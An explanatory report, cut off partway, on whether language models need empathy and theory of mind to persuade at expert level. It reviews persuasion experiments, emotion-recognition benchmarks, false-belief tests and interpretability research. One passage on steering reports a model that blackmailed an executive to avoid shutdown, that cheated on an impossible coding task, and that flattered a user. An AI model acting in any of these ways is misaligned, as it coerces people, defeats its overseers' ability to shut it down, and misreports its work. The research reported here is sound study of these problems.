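# Whether large language models have the empathy and emotional understanding needed for expert-level persuasion

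## What do empathy, theory of mind and expert-level persuasion mean?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Companies then train them further to hold conversations. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Conversations with these models can change people's political views and how much they give to charity, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues showed in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

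Whether a model understands what people feel is a separate question from whether it needs that understanding to persuade them. A model might persuade people with little grasp of their feelings, or it might understand them very well and be hardly more persuasive as a result. It is natural to assume that a persuasive model must understand its listener, because persuasive people usually seem to understand others well.

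### Empathy, emotional intelligence and theory of mind

Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things. Suppose a fundraiser for a children's charity rings a doorbell. The man who answers looks at the floor as he says that he would love to help but this isn't a good month.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why, without necessarily sharing the feeling. The fundraiser has it if she realises that the man is embarrassed about money. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, such as slight discomfort on his behalf. Expressed empathy is words or behaviour that convey understanding and care, whether or not the person actually understands or cares. The fundraiser expresses empathy if she says, "Of course, things are tight for a lot of people."

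People often have some of these without the others. The fundraiser may have taken the line about tight times from a script and say it at every door, without noticing anything about the man. A swindler can recognise embarrassment perfectly well without sharing it. A new volunteer may feel the man's discomfort so keenly that she apologises and leaves without a donation or a clear idea of what was troubling him.

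Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. It overlaps with cognitive empathy but covers much more than feelings. Perhaps the man wrongly believes that the charity only takes monthly payments. A fundraiser who attributes that belief to him can predict that he will refuse £10 a month but might happily give £3 once. If she mentions one-off gifts for that reason, she is using planning theory of mind. This means using a model of someone's mental states to choose what to ask or say in order to change what they believe or do.

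An emotional intelligence test has scored questions about recognising, explaining or managing emotions. In a test based on the doorstep scene, the test-taker might have to choose which of four emotions the man most likely feels, or which of four replies would put him at ease. Many such tests are static tests, meaning the test-taker answers questions about a finished story or dialogue and plays no part in it. Someone could get full marks on the written scene and still do very badly at the door, where they would have to notice the man's glance at the floor themselves and where his next remark would depend on what they said.

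Applying these terms to language models raises an old dispute over whether such systems have beliefs or intentions at all. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, notes this dispute and describes one way around it, which is to define the concept by what the system does or how its developers trained it. A similar approach works for cognitive empathy and theory of mind, since a researcher can check whether a model's answers and choices track what a person feels and believes. Listeners can rate expressed empathy. Affective empathy is harder to assess this way, because a model can produce sympathetic words whether or not it feels anything.

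### Persuasion and manipulation

In Jones and Bergen's scheme, influence is the broadest category and covers any way of changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way they can, in principle, resist, which excludes coercion. It divides into rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation that gives the person a false belief.

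*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), an account of research at Google DeepMind, illustrates the contrast with two chatbots. One gives a user facts that help them make a good healthcare decision, while the other uses fear to push the user into a decision that damages their health.

Some writers use "persuasion" only for the honest kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines it as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A wider sense that includes dishonest methods fits the experiments better, because a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably mix methods. Choosing only the true facts that favor one side, for example, falls somewhere between honest and dishonest.

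Understanding a listener can help a persuader reassure him or pressure him. The fundraiser who has noticed the man's embarrassment can tell him that small gifts are welcome. She can also use his embarrassment to push him to give more, by saying loudly that his neighbours were very generous.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion, letting someone try to change it, and asking again. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a typed conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten exchanges and typically took about 14 minutes.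 The researchers did not disclose whether the partner was a person or a machine. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people who met a persuader and the control group:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuader}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose 200 people rate the proposal "Close the city centre to cars", with 100 randomly assigned to a persuader and 100 to a control chat. Both groups start with an average rating of 40. The persuader's group finishes at 52 and the control group at 43, so the persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. The persuader's group rose by 12 points, but 3 of those would have come anyway, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it. If a third group of 100 talks to a human expert and finishes at 50, the expert's effect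 is 7 points, 2 less than the first persuader's.

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair. If people could choose their partner, those who were already wavering might choose the persuader more often. Chance still leaves small differences, so researchers use large samples and adjust for each person's starting opinion.

The average size of a persuasive effect is weak evidence about whether the persuader understood anyone, because different patterns of change can produce the same average. In the invented example, an average of 9 points could mean that every listener moved by 9 points, or that 18 listeners moved by 50 because the persuader had identified exactly what bothered them, while the other 82 did not move.

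Effects on behaviour can be calculated the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, so an effect of one percentage point means one extra penny donated per person.

Effects from different studies are hard to compare, partly because their control groups differ. King describes nine Google DeepMind studies, with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, that also measured attitudes before and after. Their comparison group had no AI conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' control group chatted pleasantly with an AI about nothing in particular. The size of an effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had gone.

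### Which experts?

Expert-level persuasion means persuading at least as effectively as people with proven skill or professional experience do under the same conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of these people, and their results show how much the standard depends on which kind is used for comparison.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points |
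|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 4 days' notice and 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and a say in the topics | 8.3 |

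A model with an effect of 6 points would beat the average crowd worker but fall short of the other three groups. In a headline about AI, "more persuasive than humans" can therefore mean better than the average crowd worker or better than all four groups. The AI models in these experiments beat all four. The canvassers did no better than amateurs who had won their place in a tournament, and the gap was well within the margin of error, so professional experience is a poor stand-in for measured skill.

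Comparing persuaders "under the same conditions" makes the comparison fair, but the conditions were typed messages between strangers. An experienced doorstep canvasser would be unable to see the listener's face or hear their tone of voice, cues that people rely on for much of their empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that rapport and physical presence may matter more in person. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might a persuader whom the listener already trusts.

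### Where the worry came from

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, but he didn't say how. He warned that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count any change an AI system makes to its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, whether or not anyone intends it. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google did not want to convince anyone of that. They warn that if machines came to hold most persuasive power, people's beliefs could follow those of the machines or of the few people who run them, and humanity could lose some control over its future.

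AI companies soon wrote the risk into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, next to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. Its four levels use human comparators:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
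- High: about as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country.
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

A model that matches debaters or canvassers would land somewhere between medium and high, which leaves a lot of room above "expert".

OpenAI moved persuasion out of this framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a warning level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation among the risks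 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. Both companies still call their approach to the subject exploratory. Both also define the danger by its results, and their risk levels don't require a model to understand people.

### The intuitive argument and its three claims

Many people nevertheless assume that persuasion depends mainly on understanding what someone wants and fears. On this view, a persuader who understands that only has to pick arguments that show how agreeing would bring the person more of what they want and less of what they fear. They conclude that because experts understand people unusually well, a machine that persuades like an expert must too.

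Cicero, a program from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate in private. It came first in an online tournament against 21 people in 2022. Burtell and Woodside credit part of its success to predicting what other players intended and fitting its messages to those predictions.

People draw opposite conclusions from the argument. A sceptic says that models don't really understand people and therefore can't persuade like experts. Someone more alarmed sees models persuading like experts and infers that they must understand people deeply. Both are relying on the same link between understanding and persuasion, and if the link is weak then neither conclusion follows. It helps to take the argument apart into three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

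- Language models can work out what a listener feels, believes and wants.
- Persuasion at the level of human experts depends on that ability.
- How much it depends on the ability varies with the situation.

Saying that expert-level persuasion "depends on" understanding can mean that understanding is strictly necessary, so no persuader could reach expert level without it under the given conditions, or that it is helpful, so a persuader with more of it does better, other things being equal. Jones and Bergen make only the weaker claim. They say that theory of mind "may be a helpful tool" for changing beliefs and behaviour, and they list it among more than ten mechanisms that could make language models persuasive, including wide knowledge, low cost, and training that directly rewards a model for persuading people.

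Several of these could substitute for insight into the individual. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI system can draft many replies and send whichever one seems most likely to persuade. Choosing that reply requires some prediction of how people react, but the prediction could be about people in general. Similarly, a fundraiser with a good leaflet and a thousand doors to knock on can raise a lot of money without learning anything about the people who answer.

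The two meanings also call for different evidence. A single persuader that reached expert level without understanding its listeners would show that such understanding is not strictly necessary. It would be hard to prove that the understanding was absent, though, since a model may have an ability and not use it, or use it in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any real conversation surely requires some minimal comprehension, because a persuader cannot answer an objection without knowing what it is about. The open question is whether a persuader also needs to infer what listeners feel or want but leave unsaid. To find out whether this inference helps, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same, for instance by giving one persuader information about the listener and withholding it from another.

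King reports that an AI's success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict its success in another, and that it was least effective on health. Those studies did not measure empathy, but they are a reason to doubt that persuasion requires the same degree of empathy in every situation. Someone with no strong view on parking charges may need only a few good facts, while a man who has hidden his debts from his family for years may not listen to the facts until he feels safe admitting to the debts.

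## How well do language models recognise and explain emotions?

Researchers have given language models several tests that psychologists designed to measure how well people understand emotions, and the models score highly. It is less clear what those scores mean for persuasion, since a persuader has to deal with a particular listener rather than a character in a story.

### How an emotional intelligence test works

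An invented item might read:

> Priya has spent a month planning her father's seventieth birthday party. The evening before, her brother tells her that he has booked a restaurant for the same night and invited everyone. What is Priya most likely to feel? (a) Pride (b) Guilt (c) Relief (d) Anger (e) Fear

Nobody can ask Priya, because she doesn't exist, so the people who write the test need some other way to decide which answer is correct:

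- **Emotion theory:** anger typically follows when another person blocks something we want, so the answer is (d).
- **Expert judgement:** the writers put the item to psychologists or other specialists and adopt the answer that most of them choose.
- **Consensus:** the writers put it to a large group of ordinary people and adopt the most popular answer. If 150 out of 200 choose anger, the 30 who choose relief are simply wrong.

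All of these methods would probably make anger the correct answer. But Priya may have been dreading the party for weeks and be glad to be rid of it. Her best friend, who knows this, would answer "relief" and be marked wrong. A high score shows that the test-taker knows how people usually react. That knowledge is useful to a persuader, but a persuader must also notice when the listener is an exception.

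### Models against human test-takers

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five established tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the correct answers | People | Models |
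|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Names the likely emotion, or its likely cause | Emotion theory | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Names the two emotions in a longer story | Cue patterns from theory and earlier research | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the best action for someone who is upset | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks two helpful thoughts for a bad moment at work | Theory of healthy and unhealthy coping | 56% | 86% |
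| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks a response to an emotional colleague or client | Conflict management theory | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. Models and people tended to do worse on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.46 between their scores on each question.

Schlegel and colleagues took the human figure from the test makers' original trials, whose participants were mostly university students, with some university staff and online workers. It is evidence that these models knew more about typical emotions than the average person in those groups. It doesn't show that they knew more than people who are especially good at understanding emotions, because the test-takers weren't chosen for skill, unlike the tournament winners and champion debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues chose.

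The human baseline also depends on who is tested. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. They scored 69% on the short emotion management test, compared with 52% for the Australian students who had taken the full version. The models' lead is probably real, but 25 points may overstate it. The statistical tests also treat the 60 runs as separate test-takers, although they are repeated runs of six models. This doesn't change the averages, but it makes the result look more certain than it is.

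*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) made a tougher comparison, between five chatbots and 276 people applying to become pilots. Such applicants are known to do unusually well on this kind of test, and they had a strong reason to try hard. For each of twelve difficult situations at work, test-takers picked the best and worst of four actions, and scores could range from −24 to +24. The applicants averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4, Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from the search company You.com 16.8, all significantly better than the applicants. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants.

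Some of the chatbots' failures don't show up in the averages. In one of the twelve situations, 59% of the applicants found the best action, but none of the five chatbots found it in any of their ten attempts. Gemini and You.com's assistant sometimes chose the same action as the best in one attempt and the worst in another. This inconsistency somewhat weakens the suggestion by Schlegel and colleagues that models may apply emotional knowledge more reliably than people, because people get tired or distracted and occasionally misread others on purpose.

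The text a model learned from may have included the test questions and answers. This problem, called training-data contamination, could affect all such results but is unlikely to explain them entirely. The full questions of three of Schlegel and colleagues' five tests are publicly available online. However, the answer key to the test that Mittelstädt and colleagues used was not public. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, the models led by 30 points on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, and this lead was as large as on any of the other tests.

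Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, with answers, after telling it which questions it had got wrong. Human raters judged that 88% of the 105 new scenes did not closely match any original scene, so ChatGPT-4 was not just rewording what it had seen. The 467 adults took both versions and averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other.

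Results varied more between the individual tests. The adults got 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the emotion management test, so it was too easy to be very useful. They got only 47% on ChatGPT-4's version of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, and on several questions very few of them chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Those questions may have been hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have marked the wrong answers.

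Every test in this group also leaves out faces and voices. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test has a part on recognising emotions from non-verbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use that part. The omission matters less for typed conversation than for door-to-door canvassing, and even in person a facial expression is only partial evidence of what someone feels, because the same expression can accompany different emotions in different situations.

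### Feelings that people hide

The models in these studies are now old. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for nine later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, though newer models have replaced these too. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in both English and Chinese. Psychologists and psychotherapists designed it, using GPT to draft many of the items.

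For three of the tasks, the model must pick the right emotion from a list of 62. Having so many options answers part of the complaint that multiple-choice tests are easy to guess. The tasks are:

- **Stated emotion:** a man in a new job describes colleagues who stop talking when he walks in. The answer is loneliness.
- **Hidden emotion:** Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says that he was just clearing his phone's memory, and she replies, "Oh, I see", and offers to leave them to it. The answer is dissatisfaction or anger.
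- **Emotion prediction:** Lucy, who is 18, walks in as her brother's friends are laughing at a video of her as a child in a bedsheet "princess show". The answer is shame or embarrassment.

Two further tasks test whether a model can choose the most suitable response to a social dilemma, and whether it can place a distressed person on a five-level scale of suicide risk. Finally, the models reply to emotional messages, and a judge compares their replies in pairs. The results become an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a higher number means more wins. These are the English scores, with accuracy in per cent:

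| Model | Stated | Hidden | Prediction | Social | Crisis | Average | Reply rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 38 | 50 | 67 | 72 | 57 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 32 | 55 | 57 | 64 | 54 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 67 | 58 | 53 | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 47 | 31 | 49 | 65 | 57 | 50 | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 53 | 31 | 39 | 65 | 48 | 47 | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 23 | 43 | 69 | 52 | 47 | 1263 |
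| DeepSeek R1 | 47 | 26 | 32 | 66 | 49 | 44 | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 48 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 46 | 44 | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43 | 24 | 33 | 57 | 42 | 40 | 891 |

Lv and colleagues call the leading models robust at recognising emotions and at social reasoning. A score of 60% is far above chance when there are 62 options and only an exact match counts. But every model did worse on hidden emotions than on stated ones, and none scored above 38% on hidden emotions in English. A common mistake was to read restrained resistance as hurt. In one scene, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models attributed the question to a sense of grievance, but the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

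A persuader could easily make the same mistake. If a listener's polite question is a sign of irritation, sympathy may irritate them further, and a straight answer might be better.

The low scores may make the models look worse than they are, though. A model that answers "resentment" where the key has "dissatisfaction" gets no credit, although the two may lead to the same reply. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that human annotators often disagree about emotion labels, so a model's answer can be reasonable and still not match the key. The main FACET results also include no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would have recognised and correctly named Mary's anger. However, the survey does report that GPT-4, an older model, had trouble with sarcasm, even though it was roughly as good as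 people at judging how positive a text was and how intense its emotion was.

A high score in one language or culture is weak evidence of how well a model will do in another. GPT-5 got 58% of the hidden emotions right in Chinese, compared with 32% in English. Lv and colleagues expected the two languages to test different things because, under the theory they use, Chinese conversation relies more on what people leave unsaid. They also chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, which may have made the English version harder. The tests in Schlegel and colleagues' study come from Australia and Switzerland, and Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that agreement with Western experts may reflect a Western bias.

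The reply ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.1 between the nine models' average English accuracy and their English reply ratings. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy but won only 1.4% of its decided English comparisons with Kimi K2, which had middling accuracy but the highest-rated replies. When a woman described her husband coming home late on their anniversary without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of solutions. Doubao picked up on the detail that hurt most, that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

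Part of this gap comes from style, because the judge penalised long and formulaic replies. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the nine models being judged, though Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidates' ratings with those of professional counsellors. With those reservations, FACET suggests that a model can identify an emotion correctly but make little use of it in its reply.

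### From a situation to a feeling, and back to a motive

Explaining an emotion, unlike naming it, requires some idea of what causes it. According to appraisal theory, the most common account in this research, an emotion comes from how a person evaluates an event, not from the event itself. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this helps explain why people can react differently to the same situation.

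Croissant, Frister and colleagues (2024), in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*, list several of the things that people evaluate. In Priya's case they would include:

- **Goal relevance:** whether the party matters to her.
- **Agency:** who or what caused the clash.
- **Certainty:** whether the restaurant booking is definite or only a rumour.
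- **Coping potential:** whether she can still do anything about it.

If the booking were only a rumour, she might be anxious instead of angry. If a burst pipe had ruined the party, she would have nobody to be angry with.

The reasoning also works backwards. Someone who sees that Priya looks relieved can infer that she didn't really want to host the party. For a persuader, this is probably the more valuable direction, because an emotion can reveal a motive that the listener hasn't mentioned. It can be written as a rule of probability:

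$$P(\text{motive} \mid \text{emotion, event}) \propto P(\text{emotion} \mid \text{event, motive}) \times P(\text{motive})$$

Suppose that one in five people in Priya's position secretly wants to get out of hosting, and that 80% of these reluctant hosts would look relieved at her brother's news, compared with 5% of everyone else. Out of 100 people in her position, 16 reluctant hosts and 4 willing ones would look relieved. If Priya looks relieved, there is therefore a 16 in 20, or 80%, chance that she is a reluctant host, up from 20% before anyone saw her face.

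Some standard tests already contain simple backward questions. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about their research, Schlegel and colleagues give the example of Alex, who suddenly feels afraid on his way home from work. The test-taker has to choose the most likely cause from options such as footsteps in a dark alley, the correct answer, and having forgotten his office keys. The item is easy, and the test-taker has to identify a cause rather than a motive.

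*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) tested inferences about emotion more systematically with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In different versions of the task, the models had to infer an emotion from an outcome and the person's appraisals, an outcome from the emotion and appraisals, or an appraisal from the emotion and outcome. The researchers compared the models' answers with those most human participants gave.

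When inferring emotions, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They matched the majority on 79% of the questions about outcomes. The task closest to inferring a motive was judging whether an event had fitted the person's goals. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human answer 88.6% of the time, which is about the same as the 86.1% agreement among participants because the margins of error overlap. A model can also score well by always giving the most common answer, whereas people vary. Judging whether someone got what they wanted is also much easier than working out, with no options to choose from, what a stranger wants.

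A model may also name the right emotion for the wrong reasons. It might call Priya angry because stories about ruined parties usually contain angry people, without recognising that her brother was to blame. *CAREBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's answers with those of human observers at three separate steps. The model reads a situation, then produces the person's likely reasoning, rates their appraisals and predicts their emotions. The paper also tests whether having the reasoning available makes the later steps more accurate.

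A model's explanation of its answer is not enough to establish how it reached that answer. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* prompts a model to work through the stages of an emotion theory, but presents the resulting explanations only as rationales for the model's predictions, not as validated accounts of its internal reasoning.

### What the person actually felt

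In all the studies so far, the correct answer is what someone would feel according to a theory, an expert or an observer. Empathic accuracy is a stricter standard, under which a guess is correct only if it matches what the person reports having felt. By that standard, the correct answer about Priya is her best friend's, not the answer key's.

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) comes closer to this than the other studies. Four models read people's accounts of an emotional experience and named the emotion in one word, and the researchers compared each answer with the emotion the writer had reported. They also gave the models different descriptions of the writer's background to see whether these changed the answers.

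This is closer to a persuader's problem, but still quite different. The writers were trying to describe an emotional experience, whereas a listener in an argument about taxes may be trying to hide one. A single word also leaves out a lot. Two people could both report "anger" about a new tax when one is angry at the government and the other at a neighbour who doesn't pay. Self-reports can be inaccurate too, because people may misremember what they felt or prefer not to admit it.

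Telling a model who a person is can help it interpret what they say, but it can also invite stereotypes, as it can with people. In a 1976 experiment, observers who watched the same reaction from a baby tended to call it anger if they believed the baby was a boy, and fear if they believed it was a girl. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in six models. They took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the person's gender, and counted how often each model chose each of 26 emotions.

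The differences between men and women were small. Only four of the 155 combinations of model and emotion differed significantly, and none of those involved GPT-5 mini. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. The method compares totals, so it would miss a model that switched from fear to anger for some men and from anger to fear for others. It also provides little evidence about race, age or class, or about long conversations in which a persuader gradually forms an impression of someone.

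### Emotion concepts inside a model

Test answers don't show whether a model has an internal representation of what a person feels or just produces words that tend to follow emotional text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) breaks the problem into three steps: whether the model represents the user's emotional state, whether it attends to the emotionally relevant parts of the message, and whether the representation carries through into its reply.

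The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. As a model reads or writes, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The team investigated whether particular patterns in those numbers stood for particular emotions.

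They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers recorded the average activations for the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

$$v_{\text{emotion}} = \bar{h}_{\text{emotion}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all emotions}}$$

What remains is a pattern, or vector, specific to that emotion. They then removed anything that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

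The vectors responded to meaning and not only to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt really great because he had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and all his pain had gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active. The user still said that he felt great, so the model was responding to the danger he was in rather than to his mood.

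Claude also had separate sets of representations for the emotions of whoever was speaking and those of the other party. These weren't specific to the user or to Claude, and the same separation appeared in dialogues between two invented people. A persuader needs something like this because it has to recognise when the listener isn't calm while staying calm itself.

Sofroniew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from Claude's activations which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue was feeling. When the character was hiding the emotion, the classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they tried it on ordinary documents, the passages it picked out had little recognisable emotional content, and they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They also found no sign that Claude keeps a constant record of what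 each character feels, though it can recover this information from earlier text when needed.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to Claude's activations as it worked, a technique called steering. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. A small amount of steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount towards "calm" reduced it to zero. On an impossible coding task, steering towards "desperate" made Claude more likely to cheat, even though its reasoning still read as calm and methodical.

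The experiment most relevant to persuasion involved sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A user claimed that his paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested that he was remembering only the paintings that seemed to come true. With a strong push towards "loving", it told him that he might have extraordinary intuition and called his art a profound gift. With a push away from "loving", it disagreed more bluntly. If the same happens in persuasion, a model that leans towards warmth may be pleasant to talk to but less likely to challenge the belief it is supposed to change.

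None of this shows that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that an internal feature can influence behaviour without producing any experience, and that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. It adds that the evidence so far applies to particular models and methods. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say their findings do not imply subjective experience. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) used standard psychological tests and found that models scored significantly lower than people on affective empathy, despite their strength in cognitive empathy. Such tests usually rely on self-reports, which are hard to interpret when they come from a model.

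The steering experiments leave a practical gap that matters more for persuasion. They changed the emotion that influenced Claude's own behaviour, but did not test whether changing its estimate of the user's feelings would change its choice of argument. They also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

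## What do theory-of-mind tests show about language models?

Persuaders need to recognise what people believe as well as what they feel. If a potential donor wrongly believes that a charity only takes monthly payments, sympathy probably won't change his answer, but correcting the mistake might. Psychologists have long used false-belief tasks to test whether children can tell when someone else is mistaken. Language models now solve the standard versions easily, but researchers disagree about what that shows.

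### Sally, Anne and a bag of popcorn

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, they have to set aside what they know and think about what Sally knows.

Another version uses a misleading label. Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with "chocolate" written on it. She reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent instead, Sam can see the popcorn, so the right answer changes to popcorn, although most of the story is the same.

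A test-taker could pass the original either by working out what Sam has seen and what she would conclude from it, or by using a much cruder rule, such as "people believe labels" or "the character in this sort of story is always wrong". The crude rules give the wrong answer when the bag is transparent, so a test-taker who passes both versions is more likely to be keeping track of what Sam knows. One who passes only the original is probably using a crude rule, or else doesn't understand some other part of the story, such as what transparent plastic is.

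The difference matters in persuasion because listeners' beliefs change during a conversation. Once the man has read a leaflet saying that single gifts are welcome, a fundraiser who still treats him as mistaken will waste time answering an objection he has dropped.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's altered stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%, which Kosinski compared to the level of seven-year-olds. GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that the ability, which nobody had built into the models, might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

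Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, suspected that the models had learned the pattern of the stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and made small changes that should reverse or remove the false belief. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5, with the probability that it gave to each answer:

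| Story | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original popcorn story | Chocolate | Chocolate (99%) |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| John's cat is in a transparent box, not the glass chest where he left it | The box | The chest (94%) |
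| Where does Mark, who moved the cat, think it is? | The box | The basket (99%) |

Some of GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that had nothing to do with Sam. In the transparent-bag version, GPT-3.5 correctly leaned towards popcorn when asked which snack Sam loved eating. Ullman had reported the opposite result in an earlier draft, apparently because he had typed two spaces instead of one before a sentence in the prompt.

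Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorised the easy answers, rather than give it 99% for multiplication.

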